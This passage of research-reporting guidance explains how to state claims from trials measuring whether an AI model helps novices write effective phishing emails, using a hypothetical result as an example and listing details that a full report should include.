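*Principles and Guidelines* says researchers should be able to state, in one sentence, any claim's population, type of AI access, comparison, outcome, effect size and period. If the model trial found the expected difference, that sentence might be: "Among employees of four organisations, 10% of recipients clicked within a week on phishing emails by novices with access to this AI model, compared with 6.8% for novices without AI, a difference of 3.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 4.9)."

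A headline has less room, but it should at least name the comparison and the outcome, as in "AI helps novices get more clicks on phishing emails". Any full report should state:

- what the AI was compared with, including the skill, time and information of any human writers;
- who received the messages, how the researchers assigned them and what the recipients knew;
- what counted as success, and whether rates are shares of messages sent, delivered or opened;
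- the numbers of people, messages and writers in each group, and the difference with its confidence interval;
- the model version, the date of the test and any human help the AI received;
- what the study can't show. Francia and colleagues, for example, say plainly that they did not design their survey of workers to estimate how often phishing succeeds in practice.
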